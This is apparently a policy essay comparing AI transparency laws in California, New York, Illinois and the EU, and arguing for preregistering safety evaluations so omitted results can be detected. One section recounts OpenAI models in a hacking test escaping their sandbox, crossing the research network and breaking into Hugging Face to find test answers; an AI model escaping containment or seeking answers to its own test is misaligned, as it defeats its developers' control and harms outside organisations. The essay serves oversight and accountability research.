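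A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law makes no exception for models that a company labels "experimental" or sells to only a few customers. SpaceXAI dated its Grok 4.5 card six days after the launch. If the model used enough computing to count as a frontier model, the company missed the deadline, unless it had already published the required information elsewhere.

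The duty also applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but the law doesn't define this phrase. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI could therefore argue that a Pro version, which runs the same underlying model with more computing power, needs no new report.

The basic report has seven items, none of which is a test result: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their frameworks.

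A summary can be very short. The invented company might write that it assessed biological risk with automated tests and expert review, that the model remained below its danger threshold, and that one outside organization took part. This covers the assessment, the result and the outsiders' involvement, but it gives no scores and would receive almost no points on the STREAM checklist. A court might expect more from a summary of "results", but the law doesn't mention scores, numbers of questions, human baselines or the version of the model tested.

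The required summaries also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Anthropic therefore probably didn't have to publish how Mythos 5 responded to people at risk of self-harm, or how well it could plan a voter suppression campaign. OpenAI probably didn't have to publish how often GPT-6 Astra makes things up.

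A developer can put the required information in a system card, and the law doesn't specify where in the card it must appear. The developer can therefore report a bad result on page 130 and leave it out of the executive summary.

### What counts as a misleading statement

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. These bans don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

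If the invented company writes only that it assessed biological risk, it has said nothing false about the virus test. If it writes that none of its tests gave cause for concern, the statement is probably misleading. A sentence like "the model remains below our threshold" is the hardest to judge. It could accurately describe the company's overall judgement, even though readers would have judged the model differently if they had seen the 71%. The company would have a better defense if its biologists had found serious faults in the questions before it wrote the card.

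The company's duty to summarize the results of its assessments may give regulators a better argument. If the virus test was part of an assessment under its framework, a summary that omits the most alarming result is arguably not a fair summary. But the company could say the test was exploratory and outside the framework, and a reader of the card couldn't check this.

Developers can redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This rule is useful for redacted text, but it probably does nothing about a test that the company never wrote into the document, because there is no redaction to describe.

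SB 53 gives some protection to an employee who knows about the 71%. It stops developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The section doesn't mention journalists. The law is also so vague that an employee would find it hard to know whether leaving out a test broke it.

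Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That limit is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

### New York and Illinois

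New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

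The reporting duties in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly identical in wording to those in SB 53. New York requires slightly more in the safety framework, where a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The act has no section on whistleblowers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The most important difference is that New York can add to the required contents without passing another law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office doesn't have to use this power, but it could, for example, require developers to state how many tests they ran or which checkpoint they tested.

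Illinois copied most of the same duties and added an audit requirement. The governor signed the law on July 6 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

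This leaves a gap in 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for the transparency report, so developers apparently must publish one as soon as the Act takes effect. But the report's risk summaries cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. The gap should matter little in practice, since California already requires large developers to have a framework.

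Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help projects such as Evaluation Cards, which had to gather results from scattered sources, but it wouldn't recover scores that developers left out.

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

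*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as checks on whether companies follow their own standards. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily. But the audit also covers the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements, which are in the same section of the law. An auditor who asked for the invented company's biology results could find the 71% and compare it with the card. The audit gives an outsider the best chance under any of the state laws to discover an omitted test, although it might not happen until months after the model's release.

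### The European Union's model report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

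Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and other companies must show compliance another way. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

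That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a "Model Report" with far more detail than California requires. Signatories must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". For each evaluation, they must also explain the tasks, how they scored the answers and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must compare the scores with human baselines where these apply, and across model versions and test settings.

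Many of these items would have filled gaps in published cards. Google would have had to give the expert scores it left out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro chart. A developer must describe each version on the market, which should include a Pro version, and how its risks differ. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that.

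The developer must also explain why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. The requirement to list these conditions is similar to the STREAM criterion on evidence that would change the conclusion, which none of the three reports from spring 2025 met.

Signatories must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents a company from showing only its model's best behavior, but five examples are unlikely to reveal rare problems. If the model does something alarming in 10% of its attempts, five random examples have a 41% chance of including it, and the chance falls to about 5% if it happens in 1% of attempts. The EU's AI Office, which receives the reports, can ask for more examples.

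The invented company would have to include its 71%, which is clearly relevant to biological risk. It would probably also have to include all five runs of the earlier test, not just the average. But the company decides which evaluations are relevant, and the Code doesn't require it to list the ones it left out, so the duty to report "all results" doesn't quite require it to report every test. A preamble to the chapter also says the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, which gives a company some room to shorten its report on a model it considers safe.

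Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time they put the model on the market. They can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results behind those reasons.

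The public sees much less than the regulator. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies must publish summaries only when necessary to reduce risks. A customer or journalist in Europe may therefore learn no more about a model than one in California, even though the regulator has every relevant score.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a company could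 break it by leaving out a result even if everything it wrote was true.

A confidential report is useful only if the regulator has people who can read it critically. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

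| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Publish something | Yes, by release | Yes, by release | Yes, by release | Only a summary, and only when needed to reduce risks |
| Named contents | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Same, and the regulator can add more | Same, in machine-readable form | Detailed results, methods, baselines and reasons for accepting the risk |
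| Report truthfully | No materially misleading statements, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same, with a yearly audit | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Report every test | No | No | No | All results relevant to systemic risk |
| Who sees the fullest report | The developer | The developer | The developer and its auditor | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

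### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The complaint concerned the law's requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks, not a missing report, since OpenAI had published a system card.

OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

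OpenAI's explanation may be sincere, but it shows a weakness in enforcing a framework the company wrote itself. Loose wording gives a developer more defenses, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer it. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek penalties.

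### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported

California's law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. This duty apparently didn't apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the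 intrusion to its testing.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm like this from the breach.

The remaining kind is an incident in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding OpenAI's test. The exclusion may be narrower, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The attorney general could argue that escaping from the test environment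 was outside the test's purpose. But the state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than exploited a flaw in its software, and that the incident showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

The duty to publish a transparency report wouldn't have helped either, because one of the models was unreleased and developers must publish a report only when they deploy a model. Large developers do have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI might have mentioned the breach in one of these summaries, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

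New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, but shorten the deadline to 72 hours for incidents that qualify. The EU's Code is broader. It covers a model's whole life, including development, and gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules in July, and the report would have gone to officials rather than the public.

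OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. This isn't good evidence that other companies' models haven't escaped, since no law required public disclosure.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't think the work is finished. A simple improvement would be to require developers to report confidentially whenever a model gets into an outside organization's systems without permission, even during a test. Attacks that stayed inside the test environment wouldn't have to be reported, so developers could still run hacking tests freely.

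### The case for flexible wording

Legislators had practical reasons for writing broad duties. California's governor had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models more heavily. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a much narrower bill with a "very light-touch approach". According to the summaries of earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), legislators also dropped requirements for developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire outside auditors from 2030.

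Flexible wording also works better because tests quickly go out of date. A requirement to assess catastrophic risk still makes sense when the best way to assess it changes. If California had named particular benchmarks in 2025, developers might now be spending time on tests that every leading model passes, and they would have had a reason to train their models for those tests.

Detailed rules could also discourage developers from volunteering information. The ban on misleading statements already creates this risk, because a company that publishes 200 pages gives a regulator more statements to challenge than one that publishes two. The good-faith exception reduces the risk for an honest company that misinterprets a test. Without it, company lawyers might remove the frank remarks about doubtful results that make the better system cards useful.

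### The case for fixed contents

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature wrote that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' reports weren't consistent or sufficient. But the law makes reporting mandatory without standardizing what the reports contain. Two companies can run the same virus test and both comply, one by publishing every run and the other by writing that its model is below the threshold.

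Omissions would be easier to detect if the law specified what every report must contain. If reports had to state the number of tests, the version tested, the average score and its uncertainty, leaving one out would be suspicious. Under the current state laws, a company might omit a score simply because it prefers short summaries. Specific requirements would also give auditors something definite to check. In Illinois, an auditor can confirm that a one-sentence summary exists and isn't misleading, but has little basis for calling it too short.

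A law can specify what a report must contain without specifying which tests to run. The EU's Code requires developers to explain how they ran and scored the tests they chose, but it doesn't name a benchmark that every company has to run. Developers can explain new tests just as easily, so this approach mostly addresses the concern that rules will become outdated, though not concerns about cost or about companies choosing easy tests.

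The extra cost should be modest for companies that already write the European report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, shows how the rules can fit together. It draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers offer their models nationwide. A stricter rule in one of these states could therefore improve reports everywhere.

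New York is in the best position to try this because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could start with the parts of the European report that contain little hazardous detail: the scores, human baselines, tested versions and conditions that would overturn the verdict. Developers could still redact dangerous material and trade secrets if they marked and explained the redactions. The invented company would then have to publish its 71% or visibly redact it, unless it was willing to give the state an incomplete list of its tests.

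## Registering planned evaluations and reporting all of them

A developer can give a regulator an incomplete list of its tests because outsiders don't know what belongs on the list. One proposed remedy is to require the developer to file a timestamped register of its planned evaluations before testing a new model, with the settings for each and the rule for interpreting the score. At release, the developer would account for every entry, including tests it changed, abandoned or never started.

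Researchers already register clinical trials in a similar way, and Vaccaro notes that the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, has over half a million entries. If the invented company had registered its virus test, it could still have withheld the 71%, but readers would have seen an entry without a result.

### Who has proposed which parts

McCaslin and colleagues include part of this in STREAM. To get full credit for describing what evidence would have changed its conclusion, a developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. On a literal reading, a developer that had not registered it could still get full credit by saying so. In their sample text, an imaginary developer gives its rule to the British and American government testers before running any evaluations. The developer will raise the model's risk level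 if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

That criterion covers the interpretation of results but not the list of tests. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers more of the process with a six-phase protocol. Evaluators file a timestamped plan at the end of the third phase, before the main data collection, and finish with a report that explains every departure from it. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, tried the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show that evaluators can complete the protocol's forms, but not that a developer would keep to its plan in the week before a launch. Each registration also covers only one evaluation project, so a developer could register some projects and leave others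 undisclosed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) calls for AI researchers to preregister experiments and publish negative results so that policymakers have better evidence. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a duty to account for everything. It sets out a protocol for checking discoveries that AI agents claim to have made, under which every audit started counts, including those never finished.

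A full register would combine these pieces by requiring developers to list all their planned tests and report on each one.

### A sample entry for one hacking test

Suppose the invented company wants to claim that its new model can't reliably break into a small company's network without human help. It builds 40 simulated networks and files this entry before testing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't reliably break into a small company's network without human help |
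| Checkpoint rule | The launch candidate, in a version without refusals; repeat the test if training continues afterwards |
| Effort | Highest reasoning level on sale, eight hours per attempt, same harness as the coding scores in the launch post |
| Number of runs | Ten rounds, each with one attempt at every network |
| Metric | Number of networks breached at least once, with the average per round alongside |
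| Threshold | 0 to 3: the claim stands. 4 to 7: outside review before launch. 8 or more: the company withdraws the claim and adds safeguards |
| Permitted deviations | More time for every attempt; repeating a round after a technical failure, with any earlier breaches still counted; removing up to two faulty networks, with scores given both ways |
| Pilot work | Three prompts tried on the previous model, and the best one kept |

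The company gives a rule for choosing the checkpoint because the checkpoint doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues recommend making such rules precise enough for an outsider to apply. Their template also includes an abandonment rule, which here might void the whole test if more than 5% of attempts crashed. The company includes the pilot work because Vaccaro's template has a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried during development.

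The company specifies the harness, which commits it to testing for danger with the same software it uses to show customers what the model can do. The three bands cover every possible score, so the company can't decide afterwards that five breaches were inconclusive. It can give the model more time than planned without asking anyone, but to allow less time it must file a dated amendment before seeing any results.

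Choosing the threshold still requires judgement. If the model breaches 3 of the 40 networks, the true share among similar networks could be as high as about 18% at 95% confidence. The company should explain why it would accept that rate, and readers could object before the score was known.

### A cancelled run and an unplanned one

Suppose a server fails during the seventh round, after the model has tried 22 networks, and staff cancel the round and repeat it. Later, an engineer gives the model a new tool for reading network traffic and runs an extra round out of curiosity. The final report would account for the cancelled round, the repeat, and the extra round with the new tool.

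| Run | What happened | Result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten planned rounds, with the seventh repeated | Completed | 3 networks breached at least once | Stands |
| Cancelled seventh round | Server failed; staff stopped the round before looking at its results | 1 breach, of a network that no other round breached | Total rises to 4, so outside review |
| Unplanned round | New tool, one attempt per network | 9 networks breached | Withdrawn |

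Without the register, the company could have reported three breaches and left out the other two runs. It would have had a defensible reason for each omission, since the server did fail and the extra round wasn't part of the test.

The cancelled round counts because a server failure does not undo a breach that happened an hour earlier. Counting every start also prevents developers from retrying until they pass. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and its developer can start the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is about 23%. Ning and colleagues therefore divide a fixed allowance for errors among all the audits they start. In one audit, they could analyze only 59 of 60 planned pairs of runs, so they recorded that part as inconclusive.

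*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, gives a good example of how to handle an unplanned run. The researchers froze their plan before querying the models reserved for the main test, and named a replacement in case one proved unusable. They later ran two Claude models under the same protocol. They reported those results in full but labeled them exploratory and kept them out of the main totals, as the plan had specified.

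That approach suits a research claim, but a developer would be reckless to set aside nine breaches because it hadn't planned to look for them. Developers should let unplanned results weaken a safety claim but not strengthen one.

### How common selective reporting is

The argument for a register has four premises: that selective reporting is common enough to matter, that a register would expose it, that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and that no less demanding measure would work as well.

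The first premise is plausible but hard to prove. Most of the suspicious omissions in system cards could have innocent explanations, and a skeptic could fairly say that a few doubtful cases don't justify a new system of paperwork. But the doubt exists partly because recent system cards contain very little information about whether the developer ran benchmarks it didn't report, as Carro and colleagues complain.

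Evidence from other fields indirectly supports the premise. Vaccaro describes a project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Small samples could explain part of that gap. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration reducing selective reporting, but researchers who register their plans may also be more careful.

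This is enough to justify a trial of registration for tests of biological, hacking and AI research abilities, where hiding a result could do the most harm. The trial would also give the first decent estimate of how often the results of planned evaluations go unreported.

### Vague, padded and late plans

A register exposes omissions only if its entries are specific, and companies tend to be vague even when asked to be specific. The developer of PRML, a tool for registering AI evaluations, read 29 published case studies from a Singaporean testing program that asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. According to *PRML*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a reader could work out the decision rule in only three of them. Whoever runs the register should therefore reject vague entries such as "we will assess cyber risk using suitable methods".

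A developer could also pad its plan with 300 easy tests to hide the one that matters. To prevent this, the register could require developers to mark the entries their verdict depends on. Software can do some of the checking. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a ledger that links each registered rule to the verdict it produced, and a check that fails if the write-up omits a registered procedure. The researchers would have preferred not to get two of the verdicts.

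Late registration is harder to stop. The invented company could run its virus test secretly, see a score of 71%, and then register the test with a threshold of 75%. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration". They argue that public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and a company that has already finished the test can't easily make them. This deterrent works only if someone reviews the plans.

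The company could also leave the test off the register. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats incomplete information as one of the hardest problems for auditors, and suggests tracking computing use and paying bounties to whistleblowers. A register wouldn't reveal the missing test by itself, but it would give employees a clearer rule than California's law does, because they would only have to show that the company had run an unregistered test.

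### Tests that change weekly and tests nobody planned

Developers constantly change their tests while they train a model, so a plan may be useless within a few months. The register shouldn't cover all of that testing. Carro and colleagues suggest separating tests that track progress during development from tests of the finished model, and only tests of the finished model need a firm plan.

Developers could also register evaluations in two stages. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a template in which researchers register the problem and the measure of success before training a model, then register again before the final test. Several machine-learning researchers who tried the template might have reported biased results without it. An AI developer could similarly list its tests and thresholds early, then commit to the prompts and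 harness once it had a launch candidate.

A register can be amended many times and still be useful. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) made 147 timestamped amendments during their study of how scoring choices affect rankings, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, and kept their failed predictions in the record. The result is honest but hard to read, with dozens of codes for hypotheses and result files, so a developer with that many amendments would need to summarize the ones that affected its verdict.

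A disclosed change can still suit the developer. PRML's developer publicly set a test for whether the project deserved to continue, then moved the deadline from December 2026 to February 2027 and added new ways to pass. The page explains both changes and says that the developer had already decided on them internally. Readers can judge whether the changes are reasonable only because they can see both versions of the test.

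Much useful testing, such as red teaming, has no plan. A rule that allowed only registered attacks would weaken the testing and so make the model look safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends preregistration, but it also calls loosely structured red teaming essential and says auditors should be free to change their scope as they learn. For such testing, a developer could register the subject, the testers' hours and the definition of a serious finding, and leave the methods open.

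### Whether developers would run fewer tests

A duty to report every test might lead developers to skip the tests most likely to find a problem. Suppose a developer spends 1 unit on a test, gains 3 from the information, and loses 10 if it has to publish a bad result. If the chance of a bad result is 10%, the test's expected value is 3 − 1 − (0.1 × 10) = 1, so the developer runs it. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is 3 − 1 − (0.4 × 10) = −2, so the developer skips it. A developer that could hide a bad result would run the test in either case.

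If a duty to report leads developers to skip tests, the result could be worse than selective disclosure. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models would do badly on a safety test, and developers published 30% of bad results. If they tested every model, they would know about all 200 failures and the public would learn of 60. If a duty to report made them skip half of the tests that would have gone badly, the public would learn of 100 failures, 40 more than before. But for the other 100 models, not even the developer would know that the model needed better safeguards.

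Nobody seems to have measured how AI developers would respond. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration could add stress and lengthen projects but recommended it overall. The survey provides little reassurance because those researchers weren't deciding whether to look for a fault in their own product.

The best way to stop developers from planning fewer tests to avoid bad results is to require a core set of tests as well as a register. The core set should cover biological, hacking and AI research abilities, with a stated minimum of effort for each. The EU's Code and companies' own frameworks already require some testing, though often in loose terms. Regulators could also encourage honest reporting by penalizing unexplained gaps in results instead of bad scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors and researchers who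 act in good faith, but warns against protection so broad that nobody is liable for harm. Any protection for developers should have the same limit.

Confidential reporting would help too. If a bad result reduced the developer's payoff by 4 units instead of 10, the test with a 40% chance of failure would be worth 3 − 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the developer would run it. The objection is a good reason to reject a duty to publish everything on its own, but a much weaker reason to reject one combined with required tests and some confidentiality.

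### Plans that give the test away

A public plan could reveal a test's contents, which might then end up in later models' training data. Developers can mostly avoid this by registering the test's subject, size and threshold but not its questions. Some risk remains, because a model trained on a detailed description of a test might more easily recognize that test when taking it.

A developer has its own test questions, so it could train on them whether or not it published an evaluation plan. To prevent that, outsiders have to hold the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. According to Defense One (2026), the US standards agency NIST has started a voluntary program that tests models on data they haven't seen. The program begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety,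 so it doesn't yet help with most dangerous-capability tests.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends that developers who can't publish how they generated their questions warn readers that the test will probably become less reliable and give a date after which its scores aren't comparable, and they can do both in one line of a register.

### Lighter measures

A developer that keeps its own log of evaluations instead of registering them can leave out a whole test, and readers can't tell whether it wrote its reason for changing a test before or after seeing the score. Such a log would still take less work than a register and would reveal much of the analytic flexibility behind a published score. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, asks for this kind of record.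 It asks evaluators to set their objectives before testing and, if they refine a test as they go, to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

An assurance firm made a similar objection to PRML's developer. The firm said its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, and the developer considers this the best objection so far. If an independent firm holds the plan and runs the test, a separate register probably adds little. It adds much more when a company tests its own model, as most developers do. Embedded assessors could catch omissions that a register would miss, but they cost far more and would still need a list of planned tests to check against.

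Registration may not slow testers down much. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute says it preregisters evaluations to speed them up while maintaining their quality.

### Public, confidential and sealed registers

| | Public register | Register held by a regulator | Published fingerprint of a sealed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the plan before release | Anyone | The regulator | The developer |
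| Who can notice a missing result | Anyone | The regulator | Nobody, until the developer opens the plan |
| Risk of exposing the test | Highest | Low, if the regulator is secure | Lowest |
| Main weakness | Developers may keep their plans vague | The public has to trust the regulator | Developers may seal several plans and open only one |

A public register gives readers the most information, but also gives competitors hints about what a company is building and when it will launch.

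A regulator could hold the details instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for a different purpose, in which high-risk organizations would register research plans so that an authority could screen them for forbidden work. It argues that this would leave violators with fewer excuses, and that software could do much of the screening. The EU's AI Office already receives full model reports from companies that signed the Code, so it would be a natural place to file evaluation plans. Customers and journalists would still have to trust that the office had compared the plans with the reports.

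A company can best keep its evaluation plan secret by registering a hash of the plan. With PRML, the company puts nine settings, including the metric and threshold, into a file, and an independent service timestamps the file's hash. PRML's developer says this proves only that the company set the threshold in advance, not that the result is correct. The tool still has no standard way to link the plan to evidence from the test itself. Hardly anyone uses such tools yet. Manifund's page cites a finding from *Evaluation Cards* that the preregistration field was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks.

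A company can also misuse fingerprints by sealing several plans and opening only the one that suits its result. The invented company could seal three plans for its virus test, with thresholds of 50, 65 and 80%. After scoring 71%, it would open only the plan with the 80% threshold, and the timestamp would be genuine. Platforms that let researchers keep a registered plan private until they choose to release it have the same weakness. To prevent this, the company would have to number its sealed plans in public and open all of them by a fixed date.

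The best arrangement would combine the three. For the hacking test, the company could publish the claim, the number of networks and the three bands, along with a fingerprint of the full plan. A regulator or outside auditor would hold the prompts and network designs. On launch day, the company would have to fill in the public entry, and the auditor would confirm that the company had run the test it sealed.
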